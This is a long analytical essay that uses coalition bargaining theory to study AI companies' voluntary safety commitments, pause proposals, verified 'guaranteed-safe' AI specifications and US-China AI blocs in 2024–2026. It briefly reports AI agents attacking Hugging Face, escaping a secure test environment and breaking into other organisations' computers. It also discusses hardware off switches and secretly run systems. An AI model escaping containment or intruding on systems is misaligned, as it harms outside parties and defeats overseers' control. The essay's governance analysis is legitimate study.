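Seabed mining and landmines are well-known examples because blocs acted. They show that subcoalitions can change a wide agreement or leave it, but not how often this happens. Some groups that could have gained by leaving may have stayed, and such cases attract little attention. Threats can also work without a departure. If negotiators expect a bloc to stay out, they may soften the text in advance so that the bloc joins. Looking only at conspicuous departures could therefore make treaties seem less stable than they are and miss much of the influence blocs have over treaty terms.

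Unlike the campaign for a landmine ban, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have so far stayed in the CCW, a consensus forum that took up the subject in 2013. By November 2026, 98 states supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to a campaign group's count in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the CCW's 128 members agreed to start developing rules over the next two years, but they left open whether the rules would be binding. The text uses "elaborate" because Russia refused to accept "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold argues that countries serious about such rules now have to pursue them elsewhere. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022)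 had already proposed negotiating outside the UN, as with landmines, or in the General Assembly, and recommended deciding by vote. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes that the landmine campaign left the CCW after a single failed conference. Supporters may be more patient this time partly because they can achieve less alone. A country that clears its own minefields makes its people safer, but giving up its own autonomous weapons does little to protect its people from other countries' weapons.

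## AI companies and voluntary limits, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024 the leading AI companies have signed several sets of voluntary limits, and some have announced others of their own. In most cases a company could leave without a legal penalty, and competition law may forbid a stronger agreement. Two examples from Vohra and Ray, a research race and a cartel, suggest when rival firms would stay together if they could make binding agreements.

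### A research race among three firms

In the first example, three equal firms compete for a discovery worth 1, and the first to make it takes the whole prize. Firms can pool their research, and Vohra and Ray measure the benefit of pooling by a number α. Two pooled budgets produce twice as much research as one if α is 1, and nearly ten times as much if α is 3.3.

Suppose the firms are patient, so the prize loses almost no value over time. All three together can then work slowly, spend very little and keep nearly the whole prize. Three separate firms would expect only 2/9 each, because they would spend a third of the prize trying to beat one another. If two firms join forces against the third, the pair expects

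k/(k + 1) − k/(2(k + 1)²), where k = 2^(α/2)

The first term is the pair's chance of winning and the second is what it spends. The total passes 2/3 when α reaches about 3.3. Above that level, any two firms can get more than 1/3 each by leaving an equal three-way split together, while at lower values of α no group can gain by leaving.

At α = 4, for example, a pair expects 0.72, or 0.36 for each member. Vohra and Ray's solution gives two of the firms 0.36 and the third 0.28, although all three are identical. The third firm stays because on its own it would expect only 0.12. As in the game where any pair can secure 0.8, this division holds only if a departing pair would have to split its gains equally.

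Two real AI companies would probably not produce ten times as much research by merging, so this threat may be weak. But companies also have a reason to slow down together that is unrelated to safety, since they would save the money they now spend on racing.

### A cartel with unequal costs

The second example extends the cartel of three equal firms. That cartel held together because if one firm left, the other two would split up. In this example, the firms have costs of 1, 3 and 5 per unit, and the market price is 23 minus their total output. Together they would earn 121 by having the cheapest firm make everything. If one firm leaves, the other two now do better by staying together.

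| Firm that leaves | Its profit | Joint profit of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 | 64 | 36 |
| Cost of 3 | 36 | 64 |
| Cost of 5 | 21.78 | 75.11 |

To keep everyone in, the cartel would have to pay the three firms 64 + 36 + 21.78 = 121.78, which exceeds its earnings by less than 1. Vohra and Ray therefore predict that one firm will stay out while the other two cooperate. The three firms would then earn at most 100 in total, at least 21 less than the full cartel would earn.

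Unequal costs don't always have this effect. If the price is 10 minus total output and the firms' unit costs are 2, 3 and 4, the profits each firm could make by leaving alone add up to 14.78. The cartel survives because it earns 16, enough to give every firm more than it would make by leaving.

A safety limit is like a cartel in that a company can gain by ignoring it while its rivals hold back. The two differ most in their effect on outsiders. The full cartel would raise the price from 8, its level if all three firms compete, to 12, so customers would want it to fail. If a safety limit fails, people outside the companies bear much of the risk, though they have no part in negotiating it.

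Suppose a limit would cost three companies a total of 30 in profits and prevent expected damage of 100, of which only 6 would fall on them. They would unanimously reject the limit, and no group of them would gain by adopting it, although the world as a whole would gain 70. An agreement can therefore be stable among the companies and still be much too weak.

Vohra and Ray assume that firms can sign binding agreements and pay each other to stay in them, but AI companies have done neither for their safety limits.

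### Seoul, where each company set its own limits

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework stating the level at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. A few others joined later.

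The companies accepted the same text, and none made its promise conditional on what the others did. But each chose its own thresholds, much as countries choose their own targets under the Paris Agreement, and the commitments had no legal force. A company gave up little by signing, so the large number of signatories is only weak evidence that the companies would accept a demanding limit.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign. Both are among the most important Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In December 2024 they were among 17 Chinese companies that made separate safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance.

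### Who signed the EU code

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By the beginning of August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral had signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. The first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

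Signing the code was voluntary, but the AI Act applies to every company that offers such models in the EU. The code gives signatories a simpler way to show that they comply. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the law and show its compliance another way, so it gains much less than it would by leaving an ordinary voluntary agreement. It could avoid the rules altogether only by giving up European customers.

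Each company decided separately whether to sign, and no signature depended on another. The EU let xAI sign a single chapter, whereas the states that negotiated the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had insisted that it be accepted as a whole. This kept xAI as a partial signatory, but the EU could not use one chapter to win acceptance of another.

Meta, then the best-known American developer of open-weight models, refused to sign. Mistral and IBM also publish weights, and both signed, so publishing weights alone does not explain Meta's refusal.

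### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have made their limits depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that one developer's security measures would be worth much less to society if others did not adopt them.

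Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards if its rivals do can discourage any company from relaxing first. Suppose a company would gain 3 units a month by dropping a safeguard while its rivals kept theirs, but would lose 1 unit a month if they all dropped it. If its rivals would follow immediately, it has no reason to drop the safeguard. If they would take two months to notice, it gains 6 units before they follow, and its losses take another six months to cancel that gain. The deterrent therefore depends on how quickly companies notice when a rival drops a safeguard.

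These clauses can't deter a developer that never accepted the safeguard and does not care whether others keep it. If even one such developer releases a dangerous system, the companies with conditional promises may relax safeguards they were otherwise willing to keep.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, changed its best-known promise for similar reasons. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to pause unilaterally, and it separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping while competitors continued would not help anyone.

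Anthropic still said it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Delaying is easier for a leader than for a company that is already behind. But if a company without such a policy is leading, no company has promised to delay.

### Who would have to stop together

Governments can avoid some of these problems by dealing with each company separately. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar arrangements in 2024. However, a company loses little by sharing a model for testing, while it may lose its lead by pausing.

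A month later, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI systems might become able to design their own successors before most institutions were prepared. The company supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* adds that the parties would need rules on when a pause would begin and end and who would oversee it. Anthropic conceded that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued.

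This condition makes the pause close to a pure bargaining problem. Nobody has to stop unless all the necessary developers do, so no participant has to fear that the others will take advantage of its restraint. But any one of those developers can prevent the pause by refusing.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he thought Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to continue at full speed. A company that expects its rivals to refuse can propose a joint pause without expecting to have to pause, so Anthropic's proposal alone couldn't show whether it wanted to slow down. Anthropic had also given few details beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described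 the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

OpenAI published a different view that week, arguing that democratic governments should decide the rules and that no single company or interest group should set the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The argument has merit, since people outside the companies bear much of the risk. But a company that leaves the decision to governments has no reason to slow down until they act.

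In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything, and the statement did not ask the companies for a pause. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that he wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government became involved.

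### Amodei's September plan

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that strayed as far from its developers' intentions might be able to take over the entire internet.

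His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei called that step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. If it works, rivals would notice sooner that a company has dropped a safeguard. The second step depended on other companies and, for some forms of coordination, on government help.

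Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals on the day he published them, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plan then had the support of four of the main competitors, but this did not commit them to any particular speed or delay. Later in September, Fortune reported, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a supposedly secure test environment. OpenAI was responding to its own incident, not joining a shared limit.

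### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to four layers of checks, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they try to access other systems in unintended ways.
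2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards. All six accepted these terms without making them conditional on the others' compliance. But the accord created no new legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Amodei called it only a start, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, described the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety.

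The accord's main advance over Seoul is the role for outside auditors, because a company that sets and checks its own limits can easily overlook a breach. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. An auditor with enough access might have raised the alarm. But the accord includes little about what would happen if a company ignored its auditor, and the six signatories did not agree to slow down.

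### What Anthropic did alone

On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), which outlined a law for companies building the most advanced models. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human control, and give the government a way to slow development more generally. Amodei still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

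Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes two further steps the company took on its own. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei called the waiting period experimental.

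Six weeks is a substantial delay if, as Amodei writes, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It would use up half of a three-month lead, while the 14-day wait would use up much less. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when a new model is much stronger than the last, so Anthropic's wait is only about a fifth as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. This is roughly what one would expect from a company that cares about both the risk and its lead.

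Amodei hopes that voluntary steps will spread through what he calls a race to the top. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do.

This could work well for practices that attract staff or customers and require little sacrifice. It seems less likely to work for long delays, since a rival would have to give up business to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that staying ahead gives Anthropic more influence on other companies' safety practices but also pushes those companies to develop AI faster. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record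 justifies the strategy.

### Who stayed outside

The same companies did not sign every text:

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU code, August 2025 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu AI | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | No | No | No |

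Meta's choices fit Barrett's finding that treaties attract more members when they require less. The company refused to sign the code tied to binding European law but signed two texts without legal force. However, the table also reflects which companies took part in the talks. The White House accord was an American initiative, so the absence of a Chinese or French developer does not mean that the developer rejected the terms.

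Developers of open-weight models matter more than their market share might suggest. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Suppose an open-weight developer outside an agreement is six months behind the leading companies. A limit on those companies could keep a dangerous capability out of general circulation for about six months at most, unless the outsider also slowed down.

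A group of companies can therefore gain some time without including every developer. The amount depends on how far behind the best outsider is and whether that outsider learns from the leaders' work. To gain more time, the companies would need cooperation from the outsiders or their governments, which is why Amodei's third step involves talks between states.

### The collusion objection

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which the suit calls SpaceXAI. They seek to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They allege that the public endorsements on 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their lead lawyer also argued that private agreements between for-profit companies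 should not control AI safety.

Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, reports that specialists in American competition law had similar concerns about a collective slowdown. That law allows competitors to make the same decision independently but not to agree to restrain competition. The case may therefore depend on whether a few public statements made on the same day count as an agreement.

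Amodei had anticipated the problem and suggested that the government mediate between the companies or issue a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work. The subscribers said they did not object to companies asking Congress for rules or for an exemption.

By October, the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out.

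The objection deserves to be taken seriously because a slowdown could make the companies richer and AI safer. In the research race, three patient firms that stopped competing would save a third of the prize. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. An outsider would struggle to tell from such an agreement alone whether its real purpose was safety or profit.

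A narrower agreement would be easier to defend. It could cover only specific dangerous capabilities, leave prices and ordinary products alone, and end when outside evaluators confirmed that the safeguards were ready. Legislation would go further, because each company would be obeying the law and wouldn't need a private agreement with its rivals. Without an exemption or a law, the companies are left mostly with separate promises and public appeals, which are much weaker than the binding agreements in Vohra and Ray's theory.

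### The regulatory-capture objection

A different suspicion about legislation is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledged in the September essay that critics had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting AI regulation. The worry is reasonable for any rule with a large fixed cost. An audit that costs $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 40% at a company with revenue of $50 million.

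Amodei's November plan contains some safeguards against this. It covers frontier AI, so it would mainly affect companies that can already afford very expensive training. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm even if they had complied with the new rules. A company that only wanted easy protection would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability.

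A speed limit could still favour whoever was ahead when it took effect, because rivals would have less chance to overtake. Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to explain this way, since it applied to Anthropic alone and gave its competitors time to catch up. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway, but evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

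## One safety specification for three blocs

Auditors like those in the White House accord can find failures, but they can't rule out others. Some researchers want developers to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Rival blocs could then rely on a shared system without trusting each other's tests. But they would first have to agree on the limits, and two of them might prefer to write looser ones without the third.

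### Guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world, including what its designers are unsure about.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* checks the system against the specification and produces a certificate that others can check, ideally a formal proof.

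One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a fixed bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

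However, a safety proof is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps.

Writing the specification may be harder still. Engineers already write specifications for narrow tasks, such as keeping a robot from hitting things. Defining when a chatbot's advice is harmful is much harder, because that depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July statement with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, concluded that existing methods could not yet give strong assurances about how the most advanced systems will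 behave.

### Who would write the specification

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the criteria in the specification should ideally come from "collective deliberation", but their paper is mainly about the technical problems. Dalrymple originally directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme has funded work on the political problems.

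*Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals, asked for ways to let representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks. It also asked for "quantitative bargaining solutions" for cases where people's goals and attitudes to risk can't be reconciled. For example, one bloc might tolerate an accident that kills 100 people once in 1,000 years and another only once in 10,000 years, but a single specification has to settle on one figure.

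ARIA set aside £3.4 million for this work and chose six teams. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists their projects, including one led by Markus Brill on combining safety preferences and one led by Aviv Ovadya on writing specifications through deliberation.

The programme has since changed direction. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency dropped a plan to fund specialised machine-learning research because general AI models were improving faster than expected. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on deploying powerful AI only through such verified systems had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verification tools, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann still lists combining people's preferences as an open problem. He expects specifications to matter more as AI takes over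 finding proofs, because human trust will then rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them.

Researchers are working on methods for writing a joint specification, but ARIA is no longer counting on states to adopt one in time. For now, AI developers write their own specifications. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that AI systems often ignore the preferences of the people they affect or cannot take them into account. It compares this to a voting rule that always follows one voter, and suggests that such systems may be even more dictatorial.

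### Separate systems as the fallback

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations deciding whether to share an extremely powerful AI system. If they can't agree on what it should do, they may build separate systems, and racing each other would leave less time for safety. Critch concludes that unless both nations find sharing attractive enough, it is "moot" whose values the shared system ought to serve, because nobody will build it.

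Agreeing on one safety specification is a pure bargaining problem for two nations. With three, two can share a system and exclude the third, which the pure bargaining model doesn't account for. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, recognised that members of a group overseeing a shared system might split off to build competing ones. They suggested that it might help if the system could predict how the group would deliberate when a member considered leaving.

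An agreement can also become less stable after the parties sign it. Critch proved that if the parties have different beliefs about the world, an efficient shared system must, over time, give more weight to the interests of whichever party's beliefs better predict what it observes. Suppose three blocs start with equal weights, and the system then observes something that blocs 1 and 2 had considered 60% likely and bloc 3 only 30% likely. The weights become 40%, 40% and 20%. Bloc 3 accepted this rule because it expected the evidence to favour its own view, so it may now want to leave.

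### An illustrative division of 18 units

In this illustrative example, three blocs can share 18 units of gain under a joint specification and divide them however they like by changing the terms. A bloc alone gets nothing. The Nash solution gives each bloc 6 units. But any two blocs could run their own system under looser constraints and get 7 units each, leaving the third with nothing.

Any two blocs therefore block (6, 6, 6), since each would gain 1 unit if they left together. The third would lose 6, so the three together would be 4 units worse off.

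Suppose first that the members of a pair can't transfer gains to each other. Then (7, 7, 4) is stable. Blocs 1 and 2 can't get more than 7 in any pair, and bloc 3 would need one of them to leave with it. Other divisions that give at least two blocs 7 or more are stable too, but the constrained Nash solution selects (7, 7, 4) or a version of it with the blocs in a different order. The third bloc's share falls by 2 units for every unit that a pair's members could each gain outside:

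| Payoff of each member of a pair that leaves | Constrained Nash solution, in some order |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | 6, 6, 6 |
| 7 | 7, 7, 4 |
| 8 | 8, 8, 2 |
| 9 | 9, 9, 0 |

If a pair can divide its 14 units freely, the core is empty, as it is in the game where any pair can secure 0.8. A stable division would require 21 units, and the blocs have only 18. Under (7, 7, 4), for example, bloc 3 can offer 8 units to bloc 1 and keep 6.

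Equal division becomes stable again once a pair's total falls to 12 units or less, because any two blocs already get 12 between them in the joint agreement. If the total is even slightly above 12 and pairs can divide it freely, no division is stable.

Free division is probably the more realistic assumption. If three blocs can shift gains among themselves by rewriting a specification, two blocs can probably do the same with a specification of their own. Shifting gains might be difficult for the two if those gains came mainly from dropping one constraint that both disliked.

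### What would make leaving less attractive

To make equal division safe when pairs can divide their gains freely, something has to reduce each pair's total by at least 2 units.

Control of chips and data centres could easily do this, but the result depends on who has it. Suppose bloc 3 makes all the advanced chips. Blocs 1 and 2 together can then get only 6 units without bloc 3, while a pair that includes bloc 3 can still get 14. Some divisions are now stable, but they all give bloc 3 between 10 and 12 of the 18 units and the others at most 4 each.

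Joint control would be more equal. Dalrymple and colleagues propose data centres that prevent unauthorised applications from running, and AI chips with a remote off switch. If every advanced chip needed regular permission from all three blocs, no two blocs could run a system without the third. The blocs would then face a pure bargaining problem again, but any of them could also threaten to shut down the joint system.

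Penalties depend on verification, since the third bloc has to find out that the other two have broken the agreement. A penalty of 8 units deters a pair only if the pair faces at least a 25% chance of it, for an expected loss of 2. Expulsion from the joint system wouldn't be enough, because the two can get 7 units each outside. The third bloc would also have to punish two blocs by itself, which may be difficult if it is weaker than they are.

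The blocs could instead make membership more valuable. If the joint gain rose from 18 to 21 units, each bloc could have 7 and no pair would gain by leaving. Cheaper verification might help raise the gain. Dalrymple and colleagues expect checking each new system to cost much less once good specifications and scalable methods exist. But most of ARIA's tools will be open source or under permissive licences, so a pair that left could also use them to verify a system against its own looser rules.

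Shared access to the benefits involves a similar trade-off. If the joint system helps develop new medicines, access to them gives a bloc a reason to stay only if leaving would end that access. There are good moral reasons to share medicines with everyone, but doing so would not discourage blocs from leaving.

A looser system might also be dangerous for the blocs that run it. Suppose it has a 5% chance of causing an accident in which every bloc would lose 20 units. The expected loss is 1 unit per bloc, so each member of the pair expects 6 units instead of 7 and no longer gains by leaving. If the two believe the chance is only 1%, they expect 6.8 units each and leave. Better evidence about the risk could hold the agreement together if the blocs believe it.

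The pair has no reason to count the third bloc's expected loss. That loss weakens the third bloc's position. It would get −1 instead of 0 if the others left, so it might accept worse terms to keep them in. Critch and Krueger argue that involving more groups in governing an AI system can make it safer, because a danger to the whole public would harm each of them. When a pair leaves, one of those groups is no longer part of the decision.

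### What a proof leaves open

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proof certificates will make cooperation easier, since each party can check a certificate without trusting the others much. They point out that several nuclear treaties were possible largely because each side could verify that the other was not diverting nuclear activities to military purposes.

A certificate would show whether a particular system satisfies the shared specification under the agreed world model, but it couldn't show that a bloc runs no other system. Similarly, before 1991, Iraq secretly worked on nuclear weapons while international inspectors regularly checked the sites it had declared.

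Separate evidence must link a proof to the running system. Ammann notes that people who did not produce the proof need a good reason to believe that it concerns that system. Otherwise a bloc could present a certificate for one model and deploy another.

Finding a second system is harder, because a proof that a data centre runs only authorised applications covers only that data centre. The other blocs would still need a complete list of places where a large system could run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that developers use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight, and that this could hinder international agreements. It recommends research on monitoring computing power and on hardware that can attest to what it is running.

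Secretly running a second, looser system can tempt two blocs more than leaving openly. In the example, two blocs that leave openly give up 12 units to get 14. If they can hide the second system, they may be able to keep the 12 and add some of the second system's gains. Reducing a pair's stand-alone total to 12 would therefore deter them from leaving openly but not from running a second system in secret.

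A hidden system could also undermine the guarantee for the joint system. The world model is supposed to cover everything in the environment that matters for safety, and a powerful rival system could matter a great deal. If the blocs assumed that no such system existed, the proof would still be mathematically valid but might not describe the real world.

### Should the specification favour blocs that can leave?

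Suppose none of these measures works, and any two blocs can still get 7 units each by leaving but can't transfer gains. All three could stay together by shifting the specification from (6, 6, 6) to (7, 7, 4).

The case for doing so is that an equal agreement would probably fail, leaving the third bloc with nothing instead of 4 units and the other two under looser constraints. Critch's point about two nations applies here, since a fair specification protects nobody if the strongest parties don't use it. Critch and Krueger similarly suggest that if two competing developers could agree on which of them would probably win a race, they might combine their efforts and give the likely winner slightly more influence.

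The objection is that a bloc's power to leave has little to do with what it deserves, since that power doesn't depend on how many people live there or how much AI will affect them. The three blocs in the example are identical, and one gets only 4 units because the other two left it out. Ammann wants specifications to be close to what the affected publics would endorse on reflection, and many people would probably not endorse this reason for giving one bloc less.

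Rewarding power also encourages blocs to acquire more of it. Suppose any two blocs could initially get only 6 units each by leaving together, but one pair could raise this to 7 if each member spent 0.9 units on its own chips and data centres. If the specification reflects bargaining power, those two blocs each gain a net 0.1 units, while the third loses 2 and the 1.8 units invested are wasted. Critch and Krueger's suggestion is meant to prevent a race, but it has the same weakness because it gives each developer a reason to become the likely winner before the talks begin.

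Groups could instead have influence in proportion to their size. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a study that Brill's project helped fund, proposes a rule of this kind for deciding which options a society should consent to. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer a large enough share of the other options to it. The larger the group, the smaller this share needs to be.

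Suppose three blocs of equal size, each united in its views, are choosing among ten possible specifications. One bloc can block any of the three specifications it likes least, if it finds them unacceptable. Two blocs can block a specification that both find unacceptable if there are at least four others that both prefer. Having more chips doesn't give a bloc more power to block. However, a rule like this can only identify specifications that are fair to each group. It can't stop two blocs that dislike the result from building their own system.

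It therefore seems best to first reduce what blocs gain by leaving, and then to shift the specification only as far as necessary to keep them together. What the stronger blocs get in return for staying also matters. They could receive more revenue or computing time while the safety limits stay the same. If they receive looser limits instead, some of the added risk falls on people who had no part in the negotiations. The 18-unit example treats these concessions as equivalent, but they have very different effects on everyone outside the three blocs.

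## The United States, China and their partners on AI, 2025 to 2026

Governments are still not close to writing a joint safety specification like the one in the 18-unit example. Since 2025 they have formed several overlapping groups around AI. Most of these groups' agreements cover access to chips, minerals and models, and very few limit what anyone may build or use.

### Paris and the summits of 2026

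At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive and safe. The United States and Britain did not sign. At the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. The declaration was not binding, so the two countries gave up little by not signing.

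*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes several more summits held in the summer of 2026. The G7 leaders met in France in June and had a working lunch with the heads of several AI companies. In July, all 193 UN member states took part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

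Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, began in December 2025 with a nonbinding declaration. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its June 2026 summit in Washington, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of pro-growth AI policies.

Three weeks later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed in 2025. Asia Times (2026) mentions partnerships with 28 nations, which would match that count if China is the 29th signatory.

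Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts were unimpressed by both groups. The experts noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined the Chinese group, and some thought it was mainly for show. Several also wondered what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had no public roadmap.

### The San Francisco Declaration

In November 2026 a smaller group of ten countries within Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also gives the number as ten. None of the ten partners that joined Pax Silica in June signed.

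The United States and nine other countries signed a declaration promising to protect the goods, software, materials and knowledge used to develop AI, along with ports, energy supplies and communications, according to Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026). They will set up five working groups, but the declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

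China's Foreign Ministry responded that AI belongs to all of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, adds that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs for everyone and that American export controls have already helped Chinese chipmakers grow.

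### What Trump and Xi agreed

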